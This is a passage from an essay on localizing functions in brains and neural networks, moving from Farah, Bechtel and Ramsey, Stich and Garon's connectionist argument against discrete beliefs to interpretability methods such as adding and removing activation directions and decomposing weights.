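The first part gives 1 for the first input and 0 for the second. The other part gives 0 for the first and 3 for the second. If we subtract the first part, the unit loses the first fact but still gives the right answer for the second. Both connections help to store both facts, so neither fact is stored in a single connection, but each has its own pattern of weights. This works because there are no more facts than weights. With three facts and two weights, we generally can't remove one fact without disturbing the others.

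### Damage with distant effects

Neuropsychologists often try to localize a function by studying people with brain damage. If a patient loses one ability and keeps the rest, they may infer that the damaged part was responsible for the lost ability. Farah (1994), in *Neuropsychological inference with an interactive brain*, pointed out that this inference depends on a "locality" assumption that the undamaged parts continue to work as they did before. She thought this assumption was probably false in general.

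Suppose two components excite each other, and each receives an outside input of 1 plus half of the other's activity:

$$a=1+0.5b, \qquad b=1+0.5a$$

Both components settle at an activity of 2. If an injury destroys the first, the second drops to 1, although it is undamaged. If the second needs an activity above 1.5 to do its job, the patient loses that ability too. Someone who relied on the locality assumption would then wrongly assign the second component's job to the first.

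Farah suggested replacing the locality assumption with the view that human information processing is graded, distributed and interactive. She re-examined impairments in knowledge of living things, in disengaging visual attention, and in overt face recognition. In all three cases, she argued, dropping the assumption leads to more plausible conclusions about the normal mind. She therefore still accepted drawing such conclusions from brain damage, but changed the rules for doing so.

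Her argument also depends less on distributed codes than it may seem to. If each component in the example above were a single dedicated unit, the damage would still have a distant effect. *Local representations without the locality assumption* (1994), a commentary on her article, argues that researchers can reject the assumption without accepting distributed representations. It adds that many neuropsychologists had already done so.

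Researchers put more trust in a double dissociation, in which one patient loses ability X and keeps Y while another loses Y and keeps X. Bechtel (1997), in *Dynamics and Decomposition*, noted that connectionists had produced double dissociations by damaging a single network. A double dissociation therefore doesn't prove that the two abilities have completely separate pathways. But he thought such networks produce the effect because their different parts carry out different tasks. This is plausible, but it needs evidence beyond the effects of damage. Removing two different units will nearly always have slightly different effects, and calling each effect the unit's task is uninformative unless one can also say how the unit contributes.

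### Networks at the limit of decomposition

Bechtel and Richardson treated decomposition and localization as useful but fallible research strategies. As Bechtel summarizes their account, scientists often start by assigning a whole activity to one part, as Paul Broca did in 1861 with articulate speech and an area of the frontal cortex. The scientists then find that several parts contribute to the activity, and later that these parts also send signals back to one another. Bechtel and Richardson call a system with such feedback "integrated".

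After integrated mechanisms, their book covers "emergent" phenomena in interconnected networks. Kuorikoski and Pöyhönen (2013), in *Evolution and modularity*, cite the chapter on these phenomena when discussing systems that aren't causally modular. In such a system, changing one part alters the rest in ways nobody can track. Kuorikoski and Pöyhönen argue that we then can't explain the system by its parts, because understanding a mechanism means being able to say what would happen if a part were different.

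They demonstrate this with a simulated robot called Robby, which collects cans on a 10 by 10 grid. Robby sees only its own square and the four next to it. A list of 243 rules gives one move for each possible situation, and a procedure modelled on natural selection improves the list over many generations. The best evolved lists scored 480 points, compared with 440 for one written by a person. Using one evolved tactic, Robby leaves a can in place to mark that more cans are nearby, and collects it later.

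Each rule in Robby's list has an exact meaning, and the list is localist for situations because one rule stands for each. But Kuorikoski and Pöyhönen found no separate rule for the marker trick. The trick depends on many rules that also control how Robby moves around the grid, and changing one of them affects how well the others work. So a localist code doesn't guarantee that we can localize a strategy. A job can also be localized in a single module that uses a distributed code internally.

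Strong interaction doesn't always make a system this difficult. Bechtel's example is a map of the macaque's visual system with 32 regions and roughly 300 sets of connections, about a third of the possible number. The regions still seem to do different things, such as processing colour or shape. He defends what he calls weak modularity, in which parts make different contributions while constantly influencing one another. *Getting over Atomism* likewise argues that a system may have meaningful parts even if each part's behaviour depends on context.

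The parts of a network can also become specialized through learning. Bechtel describes a 1991 system in which three small networks learned to report either the identity or the location of a letter, and a fourth selected which of them responded. During training, a network without hidden units came to handle location and one with hidden units came to handle identification, though nobody had assigned these tasks in advance. This is good evidence that learning can localize a function to a module, but the designers had already divided the system into separate networks. It is weaker evidence about a single layer in which everything shares the same units.

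### A network without separate beliefs

Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990) drew the boldest conclusion, arguing in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology* that if certain connectionist models of memory are right, people don't have beliefs. They didn't claim the models were right, and they expected some readers to treat the argument as a reason to reject them. *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture* calls this the most widely debated argument of its kind.

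According to Ramsey and colleagues, common sense treats beliefs as separate states with meanings and effects. Henry can wake from a nap having forgotten only that the car keys are in the refrigerator. Beliefs can also have effects separately. Suppose Inspector Clouseau believes that the village hotel is closed and that the morning train is out of service, and a butler says that he stayed at the hotel and came back on the train. Either belief could lead Clouseau to conclude that the butler is lying, and common sense assumes that there is a fact about which one did.

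Ramsey and colleagues trained a network, Network A, to judge 16 propositions, ten true and six false. It had 16 input units, four hidden units and one output unit. Training continued until the output was above 0.9 for every true proposition, such as "Dogs have fur", and below 0.1 for every false one, such as "Fish have legs". All the knowledge was in 68 weights and five biases, and many of them contributed to each answer. They concluded that it made no sense to ask whether the stored information that dogs have fur had played a part in a particular answer.

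They then trained Network B in the same way with one more proposition, "Fish have eggs". The two networks differed in many weights, and no identifiable part of Network B contained the extra fact. This comparison is weaker than it looks because two networks that start from different random weights usually end up with different weights even if they learn the same things. It would have been better to train Network A further on the new proposition and see what changed.

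The encoding of the propositions creates a more serious difficulty. Eight input units represent the animal, and two of these are active only for fish. The other eight represent the property. The codes for fur, paws, legs and fleas each turn on at least four property units, while those for scales, fins and gills each turn on only two. As a result, a single rule covers all 16 propositions. The score is the number of active property units, plus 4 if the animal is a fish, and the proposition is true if the score is from 4 to 7.

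| Proposition | Score | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Dogs have fur | 0 + 4 = 4 | True |
| Dogs have fleas | 0 + 6 = 6 | True |
| Dogs have scales | 0 + 2 = 2 | False |
| Fish have scales | 4 + 2 = 6 | True |
| Fish have legs | 4 + 4 = 8 | False |
| Fish have eggs (added for Network B) | 4 + 3 = 7 | True |

Two hidden units are enough to apply this rule. One turns on for scores above 3.5 and excites the output, and the other turns on for scores above 7.5 and cancels the first one's effect. The rule also gives the right answers for "Cats have legs" and "Cats have scales", which Network A classified correctly without being trained on them.

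Network A could have used this rule to answer every question without storing 16 separate facts, though we can't infer that it did. If it did, we can't remove "Dogs have fur" on its own because the network never learned it as a separate fact. That difficulty would have little to do with distributed storage. A stronger example would use arbitrary facts, such as people's birthdays, that no short rule can generate.

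Ramsey and colleagues considered three ways in which their network might contain separate beliefs after all:

- The network may have a hidden code. A computer can scatter a sentence over many memory addresses, and someone who knew the addresses could still erase just that sentence. They admitted that finding such a code in their networks would seriously undermine their argument, but thought it was up to critics to show that one was likely.
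- Each proposition produces its own pattern over the four hidden units, so the pattern might be the belief. They replied that a pattern lasts only while the network is processing the proposition, whereas you have believed for years that kangaroos are marsupials.
- The belief might be the network's lasting disposition to produce the pattern. They replied that these dispositions all depend on the same weights, so one can't be active while another is idle, as Clouseau's beliefs can.

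The second reply agrees with Hinton and his co-authors that a pattern is temporary and that the weights remaining when it is inactive are shared. Hinton and colleagues took this as a fact about how memory works, while Ramsey and colleagues took it as a reason to doubt that individual memories exist.

| | What they denied | What they kept |
|---|---|---|
| Hinton and colleagues | A separate place for each item or memory | Modules for different kinds of content, and places for roles |
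| Smolensky | Units that stand for everyday concepts | Patterns that approximately do so |
| Farah | That damage leaves the other parts unaffected | Conclusions about the mind based on damage |
| Bechtel | That parts have to work in isolation | Parts with different tasks |
| Ramsey and colleagues | Separate states for stored beliefs | Knowledge held by the network as a whole |

Only Ramsey and colleagues took the failure to localize something as a reason to think it might not exist. The others localized functions in something larger than a unit, or accepted a looser connection between a part and its function.

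### Whether a direction is a part

Interpretability researchers have mostly responded to distributed codes by looking for different parts. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) argues that neurons, attention heads and layers are not the natural parts of a network, and cites a 1981 paper by Hinton for the idea that representations need not line up with neurons. The same response follows from Bechtel and Richardson's strategy. As Kuorikoski and Pöyhönen describe it, researchers who can't match operations to parts may have the wrong operations, the wrong parts or even the wrong description of what the system does. A defender of localization can therefore attribute a failed match to the list of parts. *The heuristic of decomposition and localization* defends localization in brain research on similar grounds, although it agrees that too many studies have drawn hasty conclusions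 from thin evidence.

Researchers don't agree on what should replace neurons. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists four things that researchers call features: individual neurons, directions, entries in the dictionary learned by a sparse autoencoder, and components of circuits. Researchers can change all four inside a model. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) recommends the philosophers' account of mechanisms, which leaves open whether a direction counts as a part. According to *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026), researchers don't yet share a formal definition of a mechanistic description.

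Many directions run through the same units, whereas the chambers and valves of a heart are in different places. This is one reason to say that a direction isn't a localized part. But the parts of a heart are useful in an explanation because we can describe what each one does and work out what would happen if it changed, not because they are in separate places. Bechtel makes a similar point about the governor of a steam engine. Its arms swing outwards as the engine speeds up, and this movement closes a valve. To explain the governor, we need to know what the arms do, even if nobody listing the steps of speed control in advance would have thought of "swinging outwards".

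A direction can fill this role if later weights respond to it and changes in other directions mostly don't affect it. In the earlier network of two linear units, the pattern in which both units are equally active meets both conditions fully, because the network doubles it and nothing else affects it. But because the network is linear, other sets of axes also describe it exactly. A direction can therefore be as good a part as a unit, but a network may have several equally accurate lists of parts. We would then be localizing a function relative to a choice of axes, which is a weaker claim than Broca's about speech.

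### Adding and removing a direction

Experiments can narrow the choice. If *d* is a direction of length 1, a researcher can add it to an activation vector *x* or remove it:

$$x_{\text{added}}=x+\alpha d, \qquad x_{\text{removed}}=x-(x\cdot d)\,d$$

Here α is how much of the direction to add. Adding the direction tests whether later layers respond to it, while removing it tests whether the network's answer on this input depends on the part of *x* that lies along that direction.

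The two tests can give different results. Suppose a layer has two units and represents a feature as (1, 0) when it is present and (0, 0) when it is absent. A later unit sums the two activities, so it outputs 1 when the feature is present. The table shows the effect of adding three directions at strength 1 when the feature is absent, and of removing them when it is present.

| Direction | Output after adding it | Output after removing it |
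|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| (0.71, 0.71) | 1.41 | 0 |

Adding the second direction produces the output, although the network never uses that direction to represent this feature. Someone who only added directions could mistake it for the feature. The third direction passes both tests, although the feature doesn't vary along it. It matches the later unit's weights, so removing it always brings that unit's output to zero. The layer writes the feature along one direction and the later unit reads along another, and it isn't obvious which should count as the feature's location.

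Side effects can help tell the two apart. Removing the third direction from (1, 0) leaves (0.5, −0.5), a vector the network doesn't normally produce. If another unit reads only the second activity, its input changes from 0 to −0.5. Removing the first direction leaves that input at 0. A researcher who measures only one output would miss this difference. Even in a linear model with a 4,096-dimensional layer, a direction's effect on one output is a single number, and a huge range of directions would produce the same number.

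Some side effects of removing a direction also suggest that the part is bigger than that direction. In the earlier example of the days of the week on a circle, removing the direction for Tuesday also weakens the other days. The reading for each day falls by the square of its cosine with Tuesday, which is 39% for Monday and Wednesday, 5% for Sunday and Thursday, and 81% for Friday and Saturday, which lie almost opposite Tuesday. It therefore makes more sense to treat the whole plane as the part. By contrast, removing one of two unrelated directions in a layer of 4,096 dimensions typically weakens the other by only about 0.02%.

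A merged feature is easier to mistake for a real part. In the earlier example of separate directions for French and legal text, suppose a researcher has found only the direction halfway between them. Adding it makes the text more French and more legal, and removing it from a French contract eliminates both properties, as we would expect from a single feature for French legal text. We can see the mistake with a French recipe, which has strength 1 for French and 0 for legal text. Removing the halfway direction leaves 0.5 for French and −0.5 for legal text. A specific effect is therefore much better evidence if it occurs in many contexts, including some where the competing explanations predict different results.

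*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) accepts that directions can steer a model's behaviour, but points out that learned features are not a unique decomposition of the model's activity, and concludes that they are underdetermined as mechanisms. This seems right for a result involving one direction and one behaviour. But further tests can rule out some decompositions, as the French recipe does, so they need not all be equally good.

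Arora and colleagues' experiment with the "Texas" neurons in effect moved the activation vector along a direction. The resulting change in the model's answer is strong evidence that this group of neurons influenced the answer and reasonable evidence that it carried information about the state. To localize "Texas" to this direction, one would also want to see a similar effect on questions about the state's governor or largest city, and little effect on questions about Ohio. Even then, a slightly different group of neurons might work equally well.

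### Stored knowledge and sets of weights

Changing an activation vector tests what a model is representing at that moment, which partly answers Ramsey and colleagues. To name the capital of the state containing Dallas, a model could go through Texas or use a direct association between Dallas and Austin. Weakening the Texas neurons changed the answer, so the route through Texas probably mattered. As with Clouseau's reasoning, the question is which of two possible causes was at work, and it has an answer even though the model spreads information over many units. But the pattern for Texas disappears when the model moves on to another topic, so it can't be a long-standing belief.

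*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) proposes a method for localizing knowledge in the weights, called attribution-based parameter decomposition. It treats all of a network's weights as one long vector and looks for components of that vector that correspond to the network's mechanisms. A component can spread over many neurons and doesn't have to match a layer. The method is also meant to allow for superposition and for mechanisms that need several dimensions.

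The output unit with weights (2, −1) illustrates such components. Its weights are the sum of (0.5, 0.5) and (1.5, −1.5), and both parts last as long as the weights do. The first part produces the whole answer for the input (1, 1), and the second produces it for (1, −1), with the other part contributing nothing in each case. Ramsey and colleagues thought distributed storage made it impossible for one fact to be active while another is idle, but these parts allow it. If researchers found parts like these in a large network, they would have the kind of hidden code that Ramsey and colleagues admitted would threaten their argument.

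But we can also write (2, −1) as (2, 0) plus (0, −1), with one part for each connection. Both parts then contribute to both answers. We could also leave the weights undivided. We can't choose among these descriptions from the weights alone. To prefer the first, we have to assume that a network's knowledge comes in small pieces and that few of them are needed at a time. Sparse autoencoders depend on a similar assumption about activity.

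Even with this assumption, perfect separation isn't always possible. Suppose the same two weights store a third fact, with the input (1, 0) and the output 2. A part that belongs only to this fact would have to contribute nothing for the inputs (1, 1) and (1, −1), and only (0, 0) does that. The third fact needs no part of its own, because its output is the average of the other two. If its output had to be 5, no pair of weights could store all three facts exactly.

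A larger network with nonlinear units might store more facts than its weights could separate perfectly, while thresholds hid most of the interference. Each stored fact would have a part that was mostly its own. Deciding whether such a part is close enough to a belief takes the kind of judgment Stich described. If removing one fact from a model slightly weakened a few others, most people would probably still say that the model had stored the removed fact.
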